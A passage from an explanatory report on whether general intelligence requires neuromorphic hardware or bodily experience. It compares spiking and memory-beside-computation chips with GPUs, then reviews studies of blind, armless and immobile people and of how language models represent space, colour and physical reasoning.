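| Hala Point | Intel | Spikes, and memory beside computation | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses |
| SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden | Technical University of Dresden, with the University of Manchester | Spikes, which small ordinary processors simulate in software | About five million processors, with room for at least five billion neurons |
| Darwin Monkey | Zhejiang University | Spikes, and memory beside computation | 960 Darwin 3 chips, over two billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses |
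| NorthPole rack | IBM | Memory beside computation, but no spikes | 288 chips, enough for an ordinary language model with 70 billion weights |

Hala Point is the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel. The brain has 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses, so enough Hala Points to match it would draw up to 2 to 20 megawatts. This is no better than the 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts that *The Dimensionality Gap* estimates for emulating a brain on conventional chips. A chip can therefore copy the brain's spikes and the location of its memory and still be far less efficient.

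### When spikes save energy

Spikes seem bound to save energy, since adding takes less energy than multiplying and silent inputs require no arithmetic. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) check this in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* by comparing each spiking network with an ordinary network that can represent the same values. A neuron that can fire anywhere from zero to five times in five steps has six possible outputs, which an ordinary neuron needs three bits to represent. In general, a spiking network that runs for *T* steps corresponds to an ordinary one whose signals have log<sub>2</sub>(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up.

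Let *s* be the spike rate, the average share of steps in which an input delivers a spike. Let γ be the share of signals in the ordinary network that are zero, which it can skip. For each input, the spiking network then does *Ts* additions on average. The ordinary network does 1 − γ multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. If a multiply-accumulate takes *k* times as much energy as an addition, the spiking network uses less energy on arithmetic roughly when

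*Ts* < *k*(1 − γ)

But the chip also has to move the signals, and it sends each spike as a separate message that needs an address and a route. Yan and colleagues estimate, based on figures for the first Loihi chip, that sending a spike to the next core takes 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A bit in a regular stream of data takes only 0.25 picojoules. The ordinary network can use less energy by sending all its signals in such a stream, including the zeros, than by sending only the non-zero ones as separate messages.

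One of their tests ran VGG16, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs. With *T* = 5, the spiking version was right 91.8% of the time and the ordinary one 92.2%. The spike rate was 7.1%, and 19.9% of the ordinary network's signals were nonzero. So the spiking network did 5 × 0.071 = 0.355 additions per input, while the ordinary one did 0.199 multiply-accumulates. The table uses an assumed *k* of 3 and their figures of 0.054 picojoules per addition and an average of 0.64 trips between cores per signal.

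| Picojoules per input | Spiking | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moving signals | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The spiking network uses about 40% less energy for arithmetic, but arithmetic is such a small part of the total that the network still uses 37% more energy overall. This rough calculation leaves out the energy for fetching weights, which is small here because the chip reuses each fetched weight many times. The full calculation by Yan and colleagues gives 41% more.

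In a more general case with *T* = 5, where 80% of the ordinary network's signals are zero, they find that spikes save energy only if the spike rate is below 5.7%. This threshold depends on the hardware, and ranges from 3.4% to 10.8% when they raise or lower the energy needed to move data by half.

Language models are particularly poorly suited to spiking, because about a third of the possible spikes occur. At that rate, it takes less energy to send every time slot in a regular stream, including the empty ones, than to send only the spikes. The spiking version then sends *T* bits for each signal, one per time slot, while the ordinary version sends log<sub>2</sub>(*T* + 1). With *T* = 15, that is 15 bits instead of 4, or 3.75 times as many. The calculated energy use of a spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, was 3.79 times that of the ordinary version.

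Engineers could improve these results by reducing the energy needed to send a spike. Sending a spike now takes twelve times as much energy as sending a bit in a regular stream, and the spiking network uses less energy in only one of the 12 VGG16 comparisons. If a spike took no more energy to send than a bit, the network would use less in all 12. Engineers could also have each neuron represent a value by the timing of a single spike, in which case the network would use less energy in 7 of the 12.

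Yan and colleagues assume that both networks run on similar specialised chips, so a neuromorphic chip may still use less energy than a GPU. But much of that saving would come from keeping memory beside computation, which also helps networks that don't use spikes.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues adapted a small language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2. The model suits the chip in two ways. Every weight is −1, 0 or +1, apart from a shared scaling factor, so the chip can subtract, skip or add instead of multiplying. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, whereas most language models look back over all the earlier words. Its neurons exchange 16-bit numbers, so it isn't a spiking network in the strict sense.

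The team spread the model over 24 chips and compared it with two language models of similar size running on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU made for devices such as robots. The table shows the results for generating text.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million weights, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 |
| 400 million weights, Jetson | 13–15 | 719–1,200 |
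| 500 million weights, Jetson | 13–15 | 785–1,200 |
| The Loihi 2 model, on an H100 | 13–14 | 9,800–10,100 |

Loihi 2 was nearly three times as fast as the small GPU and used a little over half as much energy per token. Abreu and colleagues describe the Loihi 2 figures as estimates from a preliminary version, although they say they measured the power of the 24-chip system directly. They had not yet put the first and last layers on the chips, and the last layer alone would take about seven more chips.

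The chips in this comparison also ran different models. The larger model on the Jetson, Alibaba's Qwen2, averaged 51% on six sets of test questions, while the Loihi 2 model averaged just under 40%. Some of the energy saving may therefore come from running a simpler and less capable model.

The H100 ran the same model and did much worse, but every test involved a single user. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch all the weights, and it can then use them for many other users without fetching them again. With one user, most of its arithmetic circuits are idle. When the H100 read a long prompt, which let it process many tokens at once, it used as little as 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. So Loihi 2 looks promising for a device that serves one person, but these results don't show that it would save energy in a busy data centre.

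All these models are very small. The Loihi 2 system generates 41.5 tokens a second at 405 millijoules per token, so it draws about 17 watts. That is about as much power as a human brain uses, but the model it runs is thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

### Larger models and projected savings

Some of the same researchers have since trained the model to set small signals to zero (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*). Each part of the network learns its own cutoff, and training penalises nonzero signals. When a signal is zero, Loihi 2 can skip all the weights it would have been multiplied by. The method removed up to 76% of the multiply-accumulates, while the average test score fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

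Richter and colleagues project that the quieter model would write 224 tokens a second at 75 millijoules each. They calculated these figures from measurements of the earlier model, without running the new one on the chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that other work on Loihi 2 has used as little as a tenth of the energy of small GPUs and run up to four times as fast. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a spiking language model with 1.5 billion weights that was about 20 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. The model ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

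The largest spiking language models were trained on conventional chips. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. For *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, through further training on Nvidia GPUs. The converted model kept over 95% of the original's average score on general tests. A neuromorphic chip could run it by turning each number into a series of spikes.

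In a simulation of a neuromorphic chip, using spikes cut power by almost half compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. But energy is power multiplied by time, so this saves energy only if the spiking version takes less than about twice as long.

IBM has done more with larger models, using NorthPole, a chip without spikes. Each chip has 256 cores, with 224 megabytes of memory spread among and beside them, and the weights stay on the chip while it works. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack that runs three copies of a language model with eight billion weights. Each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, and the rack draws 30 kilowatts. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images.

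NorthPole's on-chip memory takes up so much space that one copy of the eight-billion-weight model needs 84 chips, though it would fit on a single H100. NorthPole also runs only trained models, so IBM has to train them on other hardware.

### A chip for reconstructing brain surfaces

In July 2026 a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University reported one of the largest speed advantages over a GPU (*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, *Science*, 2026). Their chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain from incomplete, noisy data. Software starts with a simple surface and bends it in many small steps, using a neural network to determine where the points on the surface should move at each step.

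A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a value. Yang's team stores the network's weights in memristors. An input voltage produces a current in proportion to the stored weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire, much as Mead proposed. Once set, a memristor's resistance drifts in a predictable way. Yang's team uses this drift, which engineers normally treat as a defect, to replace some of the digital calculations that control the steps.

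Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that each step takes 2.12 milliseconds and that, according to the team, the chip is 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia A100 systems. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since released much faster GPUs. The chip is only 4 to 36 times faster than other specialised chips, according to Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026). Some of its lead over the GPU therefore probably comes from being built for one kind of calculation.

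The result could be valuable in medicine, where surgeons may want a model of a patient's brain during an operation. But Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) greatly overstates the result in its title. The chip is fast at solving equations that describe gradual change, and the team hasn't shown that it can hold a conversation or plan a journey. Matching the brain's speed at one task doesn't show general intelligence, since a pocket calculator is much faster than a brain at arithmetic.

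### Learning on the chip

Brains learn while they work, so a neuromorphic chip might have its greatest advantage in learning. Loihi chips can change their synaptic weights during use. The rule for changing a synapse normally uses only local information, such as recent spikes on its two sides, perhaps with an added signal for reward or error. The chip can therefore learn without sending data to a GPU or propagating errors backwards through the whole network.

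In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland reported that a network on the first Loihi chip had learned to recognise ten substances by smell. It learned each substance from one set of readings from 72 chemical sensors, and could still recognise it after the researchers corrupted many of the readings. This looked like the rapid learning of animals. But when Nik Dennler and colleagues repeated part of the study, the network had trouble recognising a new recording of the same substance. They also found that a simple lookup table could do the original task at least as well.

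In 2025, Elvin Hajizada and colleagues had Loihi 2 learn to recognise new objects from a few examples without forgetting earlier ones. They reported accuracy close to that of methods that store old examples and retrain on them. Each update was about 70 times as fast as with the best alternative on a small GPU, and used about 5,600 times less energy.

If language models could learn like this, they would overcome one of their main weaknesses, their fixed weights. But learning to recognise a few more objects is much easier than updating everything a language model knows. The SpikingBrain models and the model on Loihi 2 were trained on GPUs. The lookup table also shows that a task can seem to require brain-like learning when a very simple program can solve it.

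### Computers made of living neurons

A few teams use real neurons instead of copying them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues described a dish of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. The electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was in the video game Pong, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received regular stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The rallies got longer within about five minutes of play.

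Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the experiment, began selling a computer with living neurons in 2025. Such machines interest anyone who suspects that only living tissue can produce human-like intelligence. But the neurons played Pong worse than an ordinary program does, and they need a constant supply of nutrients. For now, these computers are more useful for studying neurons and testing drugs than for building intelligent machines.

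### Whether any chip has an ability that GPUs lack

A GPU can calculate anything that a digital neuromorphic chip such as Loihi 2 calculates, because both follow exact rules. Abreu and colleagues relied on this to test their implementation of a language model on Loihi 2. They simulated the model on conventional hardware, and the chip's output closely matched the simulation.

Richter and colleagues credit neuromorphic chips with "a capability GPU architectures fundamentally lack", meaning the ability to turn scattered zeros into higher speed. A GPU works on many numbers in lockstep and reads its memory in large blocks, so it gains little by skipping individual weights. It can still give the same answer, but more slowly and with more energy. A digital simulation of the brain-surface chip would be approximate because the chip is partly analog. GPUs can still do the same reconstruction, so the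 team was able to compare the chip's speed with theirs.

On small devices, however, a large enough saving in energy or time makes new tasks possible. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports on a design that classifies emotions from electrical signals on the scalp in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard networks. Another chip, Speck, draws between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts for typical vision tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model*. A data-centre GPU uses hundreds of watts, far too much for a hearing aid. Speed matters too, because a robot that takes too long to notice a slipping cup will drop it, even if it calculates the right grip.

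But general intelligence doesn't seem to require reactions within microseconds. People take about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and even the small GPU in the Loihi 2 comparison produced a token in less time than that. Power use alone also doesn't measure how much work a chip does, as *More than MACs* (2025) points out for brains and GPUs. Speck uses far less power than an H100, but it can't run a large language model.

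### The hardware lottery

Supporters of neuromorphic chips can reply that nobody has given the chips a fair trial. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described how an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training them by the 1980s, but deep networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers trained them on GPUs, chips developed for video games.

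There is good evidence that something similar has held back spiking networks. Pan and colleagues say that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training. The neuron in the example above has to finish one step before it can start the next, while a GPU works best when it can do many steps at once. A neuron also either spikes or doesn't, so a slight change to a weight often leaves the output the same, which makes it hard to tell whether the change was an improvement. Researchers therefore simplify the neurons until a GPU can train them. Networks like SpikingBrain use these simplified neurons, so their results are weak evidence of what a network designed for neuromorphic hardware could learn.

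The same objection applies to the energy results of Yan and colleagues, even though they assumed a chip well suited to spikes. The test networks mostly used spike counts to imitate ordinary numbers, which an ordinary network handles more directly. The spiking networks did much better when the timing of a single spike carried the value, and codes that make more use of timing might do better still.

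However, the reply accounts only for the lack of *large* successes. A GPU can simulate small spiking networks, and researchers have had neuromorphic chips for decades. Small neural networks were already useful before they had suitable hardware, and by the 1990s they were reading handwritten numbers on cheques. If spiking networks had a much better way of learning, we would expect some sign of it in small experiments. A lookup table could match the results of the smell experiment, which had at first seemed to be such a sign. The 2025 study of learning on Loihi 2 is more encouraging, but the gains were mainly in time and energy.

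IBM's choices also count somewhat against the reply. Its earlier neuromorphic chip, TrueNorth, used spikes, and IBM had strong reasons to make them work. For NorthPole, its engineers kept the memory beside the computation but dropped the spikes. But they dropped them partly to run the kinds of networks customers already used, so the lottery may have influenced that decision too.

Suppose someone finds a spiking method that learns language from as few words as a child hears. If it runs on a digital neuromorphic chip, a GPU can run it too, though perhaps hundreds of times more slowly. That could make it too expensive for most organisations, but companies that own 100,000 GPUs might still afford it if they could divide the work among those GPUs. In practice, general intelligence would need neuromorphic hardware only if the slowdown were too large for even those companies to overcome.

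## What people and language models know without bodily experience

Researchers can't test whether intelligence needs a body by raising a child without one. But they can study people who have lacked a sense or a kind of movement since birth, and language models, which have learned most of what they know from text. If understanding space, actions or the look of things depends on bodily experience, people and machines without that experience should have clear gaps in their knowledge.

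### Kittens in a carousel and children who cannot crawl

Held and Hein's carousel experiment is the classic evidence that animals need to move themselves in order to learn. Eight pairs of kittens grew up in the dark and then spent three hours a day in a lit carousel, one of each pair walking and the other riding in a basket. After about 30 hours, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided a sheet of glass over a steep drop. The kittens that rode in baskets did neither reliably.

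However, the kittens in the baskets caught up after only two days of walking around in a lit room. They too then stretched out their paws and kept away from the drop. They had apparently lacked only the connection between what they saw and how they moved. The tests also required a physical response, so the experiment doesn't show that these kittens understood less about their surroundings.

Babies who can crawl do better at some tests of spatial memory. If an experimenter hides a toy several times in one place and then openly hides it in another, young babies tend to keep searching in the first place. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes a study of babies aged eight and a half months, in which those who could crawl or had moved around in a baby-walker did better than the rest. Because the babies who had used walkers also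 did better, it is harder to argue that crawlers do well only because they are more mature.

Children who have never moved around by themselves provide a stricter test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type II, the intermediate form, learn to sit but can't crawl or walk. Rivière and colleagues tested children with type II who had never driven a powered wheelchair either.

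| Children with the disease | Task | Result compared with healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| 12, aged 21 to 36 months | Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has turned half a circle | No difference |
| 14, aged 20 to 36 months | Find an object that has moved out of sight among three hiding places | Better |
| 12, aged 24 to 37 months | Understand and use French words for spatial relations | Equal understanding, better use |

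The children with the disease were particularly good at using the French for "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions to learn. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that these children rely on words to get other people to move things for them, and that they watch their surroundings more closely. The researchers conclude that children can develop spatial skills without moving around by themselves, but warn that the brains of children with the disease may develop differently from other children's. Crawling could still be the usual way to learn about space.

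*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2002 study of 96 patients aged 6 to 18 by Alexander von Gontard and co-authors. The patients had normal intelligence, and the adolescents scored higher than healthy young people.

The evidence is less clear for type I spinal muscular atrophy, the severe form, in which untreated children never learn to sit. In one experiment, 12 children with type I matched pairs of pictures by looking at them while a device tracked their eyes. They did as well as healthy children when the pictures were identical, but worse when they had to match capital letters with small ones. In *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that general intelligence was mostly intact in types II and III but varied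 widely in type I. In one group of 20 treated children with type I, 11 scored below the normal range and three above average.

These children might score low because their lack of movement lets them explore very little. But they are also short of a protein that seems to matter for brain development, and many of the tests require speech or movement. Until researchers can separate these causes, the results for type I are only weak evidence about whether intelligence needs a body.

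### Recognising actions without arms

When people watch someone wave, parts of the brain that control their own arms become active. Some psychologists think people understand actions by imitating them unconsciously in this way. Someone born without arms has never controlled an arm, so on this theory they should have trouble understanding what other people do with theirs.

*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation, the participants could recognise, predict and remember arm movements as well as other people. In one experiment, they watched an actress mime actions such as playing a guitar. They first saw a third of a second of each action, then slightly longer clips until they could name it.

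*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) partly revised this conclusion. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested three more people, bringing the total to eight, and compared them with 27 people with typical limbs. The eight still recognised mimed actions at least as quickly as the others, but they did worse when the actor was visible only as 12 dots of light, mostly at the joints. The table leaves out one of the eight, who also lacked legs.

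| Median number recognised, out of 20 | Seven people born without typical arms | People with typical limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions shown as dots | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions shown as dots | 18 | 17 |

The person without legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action, so experience of moving a limb seems to help when there is very little to see. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare this to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room but isn't necessary in a quiet one. All eight had watched other people use their arms all their lives, so they may have learned by sight most of what others learn by moving.

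### What blind people know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes an experiment on what blind people know about how animals look. Twenty adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults each sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles of animals with a similar shape, then sorted them again by skin texture and again by colour.

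For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put them in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but knowing that a flamingo is a bird doesn't reveal that it is pink. The result would be surprising if blind people relied on remembered descriptions, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two, such as "black and white", while their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent.

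The mistakes support this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, which is a reasonable guess about a land mammal. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the wolf, while most blind people chose the gorilla. Blind people were also more likely than sighted people to say that sharks have scales, which is correct, although the scales are too fine to see easily.

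Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition...*, give a different reason for the low agreement about colour. If sighted people's language contains little usable information about the colours of animals, blind people may fail to learn them simply because people rarely mention, for example, that a crow is black.

Blind people do understand how colour works. In a 2021 study by some of the same researchers, participants heard about invented objects, such as a yellow, triangular gadget the size of a thumb, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way as sighted people*. Because the objects were invented, participants couldn't have memorised facts about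 them.

### Learning through touch

Deafblind people lack sight and hearing, the senses that give most people their information about distant things. Helen Keller, who lost both at 19 months, learned language from the age of seven as her teacher spelled words into her hand, and later earned a university degree. In the Soviet Union, the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov and his colleagues taught deafblind children at a boarding school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, and four of their pupils also earned degrees, graduating in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977. One of them, Alexander Suvorov, became a professor and wrote more than 270 publications.

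*Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist* (Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues, 2024) shows that all four had seen or heard a good deal as children, though Meshcheryakov's supporters presented them as proof that education can build a mind almost from nothing.

| Graduate | Sight | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri Lerner | Lost at 4 | Lost at 7 |
| Alexander Suvorov | Very poor by 4 | Poor by 9 |
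| Natalia Korneeva | First problems at 2½ | Began to fail by 11 |
| Sergey Sirotkin | Lost at 5 | Impaired from birth |

The graduates later made this point themselves, and Meshcheryakov had never hidden it.

In one of the most extreme known cases of sensory loss, a girl called Kaata Ragnhild lost sight, hearing, taste and smell when she was three. Meshcheryakov (1974), in *Awakening to Life*, reports that she had no schooling until she was 15. By then she sat in one place all day and showed no interest in what was happening around her. Once teaching began, she progressed faster than the average deafblind child. She had had three years of ordinary experience, but she depended on touch and movement to learn anything new.

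Soviet researchers described other untaught deafblind children in similar terms. Bakhurst and Padden (1991), in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*, caution that this evidence is fragmentary, anecdotal and partly based on parents' memories. If the descriptions are roughly right, a working body was not enough for these children to develop normally, and they also needed contact with other people. That fits Turing's remark that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

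Meshcheryakov himself gave the body a larger role. He thought a deafblind child's mind develops through shared practical activity, such as learning to eat with a spoon while an adult guides the child's hand. He rejected the popular idea that the mind awakens when the child grasps the meaning of a first word. We can't tell from the Zagorsk cases whether the physical activity or the adult's guidance mattered more, because the children always had both.

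None of the people in these studies lacked every sense. The blind participants could hear and touch, and the children with spinal muscular atrophy had normal sensation. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* reports that even people deafblind from birth usually keep some sight or hearing. The studies show that people who lack sight, arms or the ability to walk can still understand a great deal about what these normally teach, but they can't show what would happen to someone with no bodily experience at all. Chalmers's pure thinker remains a thought experiment for humans, but a language model trained only on text comes fairly close to it, except that the model receives text.

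### How models judge sounds, colours and actions

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar two sensations are. The questions covered pitch, loudness, colour, taste, speech consonants and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). For example, a model might read the frequencies of two tones and rate their similarity. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of people who had experienced the sensations.

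The ratings were correlated for all six. The researchers could use the models' answers about colours to reconstruct the colour wheel, in which red shades into orange on one side and purple on the other. The answers about pitch formed a spiral, because tones an octave apart sound alike to people even though other tones lie between them.

The form of the questions may have helped the models. They received colours as codes giving the amounts of red, green and blue, so they could get some answers by comparing numbers. That doesn't explain the pitch spiral as easily, because a model has to have learned something about how people hear music to treat 220 and 440 hertz as sounding alike.

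In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer limit by comparing people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from OpenAI and Google models. The ratings covered, for instance, how strongly people experience what a word refers to through sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet when dealing with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses, such as whether a word is pleasant. They matched less well on sensory features and worst on those involving movement.

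Someone who thinks concepts depend on the body would predict roughly this result. But the ratings measure how people experience things, and a model could be right that people kick footballs while misjudging how much they would say a football involves the torso. A model that matches people's ratings poorly could still give good advice about football.

Researchers disagree about how much adding images to training helps. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual features. Marjieh and colleagues found no special improvement on colour in GPT-4, which had also learned from images. The models in both comparisons also differed in size and training, so neither study isolates the effect of images. In 2021 Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick compared models, with better controls, by training some on text with images or video and matching ones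 on the text alone. The extra data made no significant difference to how well the models understood words. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit today.

### Finding a map inside a language model

A model's answers don't show how it arrives at them. Spiegel suspects that apparent models of the world are often collections of rules of thumb. Researchers look for something more organised by trying to read facts from a network's internal activity with a simple program called a probe.

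In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geography inside Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned from text. They worked as follows:

1. They gave the model the names of tens of thousands of places, one at a time, and recorded its internal activity after each name. In the largest model, one layer's activity is a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. For most of the places, they also gave the probe the true latitude and longitude. The probe learned a weight for each of the 8,192 numbers, so that multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results came as close as possible to the latitude. It learned another set of weights for longitude.
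3. They then applied the same weights to places that the probe had not seen.

The probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in the positions of places around the world. It did much worse for places within New York City, presumably because less of the training text depends on where they are.

The probe uses the same weights for every place, so it is too simple to contain a list of where each city is, and that information has to come from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark also checked whether the probe had only learned which country each place was in. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, it placed cities in those countries less accurately, but still much better than chance.

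A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Still, finding a rough map inside a text-only model is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model knows nothing about space beyond which words go together. People have written enough about borders, journeys and distances for a network to reconstruct such a map.

### Whether text and images lead to the same map

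*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and co-authors, suggests that networks trained on text and networks trained on images will organise what they learn in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because text and images both reflect the same world. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of things, with text and images as two such shadows.

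"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether image models and language models treat the same things as similar. It used about 1,000 pictures with captions and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of model. Better language models generally agreed more with the image models. In the best case, only about 16% of the neighbours matched, though chance would give about 1%. The paper leaves open whether this is strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

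Balestriero and LeCun's proof about captions and photographs gives the hypothesis some mathematical support. Two other papers from 2026 weaken the evidence for it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of similarity rise just because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, the evidence that whole maps converge largely disappeared, although the models still tended to agree about which items are neighbours.

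*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, reports that even this agreement falls sharply when the test includes millions of items instead of a thousand. In a small collection, a dog's nearest neighbours are the few other dogs, so two models can agree just by grouping dogs together. With millions of items, they must also agree on which dogs are most alike. Models trained on text and on images therefore seem to share broad categories more than fine detail. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed about birds and fish in general but less about particular mammals.

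### Tests of spatial and physical reasoning

Similar internal maps would be of little use if models couldn't reason about physical situations. In 2019, Yonatan Bisk, a co-author of the World Scopes paper, and other researchers introduced PIQA, a written test of such reasoning. It asks people or models to choose the better of two ways to do an everyday task. For example, to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, the better method is to squeeze the bottle *before* placing it against the yolk, then let go.

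Later tests use puzzles, photographs or video. SimpleBench consists of written trick questions, many about everyday objects. One question is how many whole ice cubes will be left in a hot frying pan. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. VSI-Bench consists of questions about distances, sizes and routes in videos of rooms. Answering a question in MMSI-Bench requires combining several photographs taken from different positions.

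| Test | People | Best model when the test was new | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 95% | 77% (2019) | 90% (2021) |
| SimpleBench | 84% | 42% (2024) | About 80% (early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | Under 5% (early 2025) | 85% (early 2026) |
| VSI-Bench | 79% | 45% (2024) | 69% (late 2025) |
| MMSI-Bench | 97% | About 40% (early 2025) | 43% (late 2025) |

Models now outscore the average person on the grid puzzles and have almost caught up with people on written questions about everyday physics. A four-point difference on SimpleBench means little, because the human score comes from only nine people. Much of the progress on PIQA came from a model trained only on text, which counts against the view that nobody writes everyday physical knowledge down.

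The gap between people and models was still wide for video and photographs at the end of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench scores can't show how large the gap is today, but the tests do show where models had difficulty. "Thinking in Space", the paper that introduced VSI-Bench, attributes most of the mistakes made by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to faulty spatial reasoning, such as losing track of directions, and relatively few to failing to recognise objects. The model got better at comparing distances when it first drew a rough map of the room.

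The later VSI-Bench score comes from SenseNova-SI, a model trained on about eight million examples of spatial questions. The model improved without a body, which suggests that part of the gap was due to a lack of suitable training. But high scores on such tests can mislead. Ellis Brown and co-authors showed in 2025 that a model can learn to answer many VSI-Bench questions without seeing the video, because rooms and furniture tend to have standard sizes, just as a blindfolded person could guess the height of a table. A fair test therefore has to include rooms where guessing from standard sizes gives the wrong answer.

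All these tests ask for answers in words, numbers or grids. Controlling a real robot takes additional skills that they don't measure.

### Borrowed experience

When a model correctly predicts that a dropped glass will break, it may have learned this from text by someone who once dropped a glass. Critics can therefore say that its success shows only that a machine can learn from people's bodily experience.

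This knowledge comes largely from bodily experience, but a machine that learns from people's experience doesn't need a body of its own, just as students can learn geometry without surveying land. Someone blind from birth can likewise learn from others that a flash is shorter than a glow.

Blind people do have an advantage over a text-only model. Locke observed that a blind person who hears that a statue is round can connect the word with round things they have touched. A text-only model has no experience of its own to connect with any word. These models' results on PIQA suggest that they can use words well without such connections, at least when answering written questions about shapes and objects.

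New questions are a good way to check whether models are only repeating what they have read, much as the invented gadgets were for blind people. Most of SimpleBench's questions are unpublished, so a model can't look up the answers, and the benchmark's makers write them so that the most familiar-sounding answer is often wrong. The recent scores suggest that models can apply what they have read about other people's experience to situations that nobody has described to them.

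Language models can't borrow everything that people learn from bodily experience. LeCun points out that people plan most movements without words, which may explain why Xu and colleagues found the poorest match for movement. A model also can't borrow what nobody has experienced yet. Suppose a company makes a new plastic that becomes slippery when warm. Anyone who picks up a warm piece will notice immediately. A language model might guess it from the plastic's chemistry, but to be sure it would need a measurement or a report from someone who had handled the plastic. A laboratory instrument could supply the measurement, so the model needs some contact with the world but, even here, not necessarily a body.

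## What robots have shown

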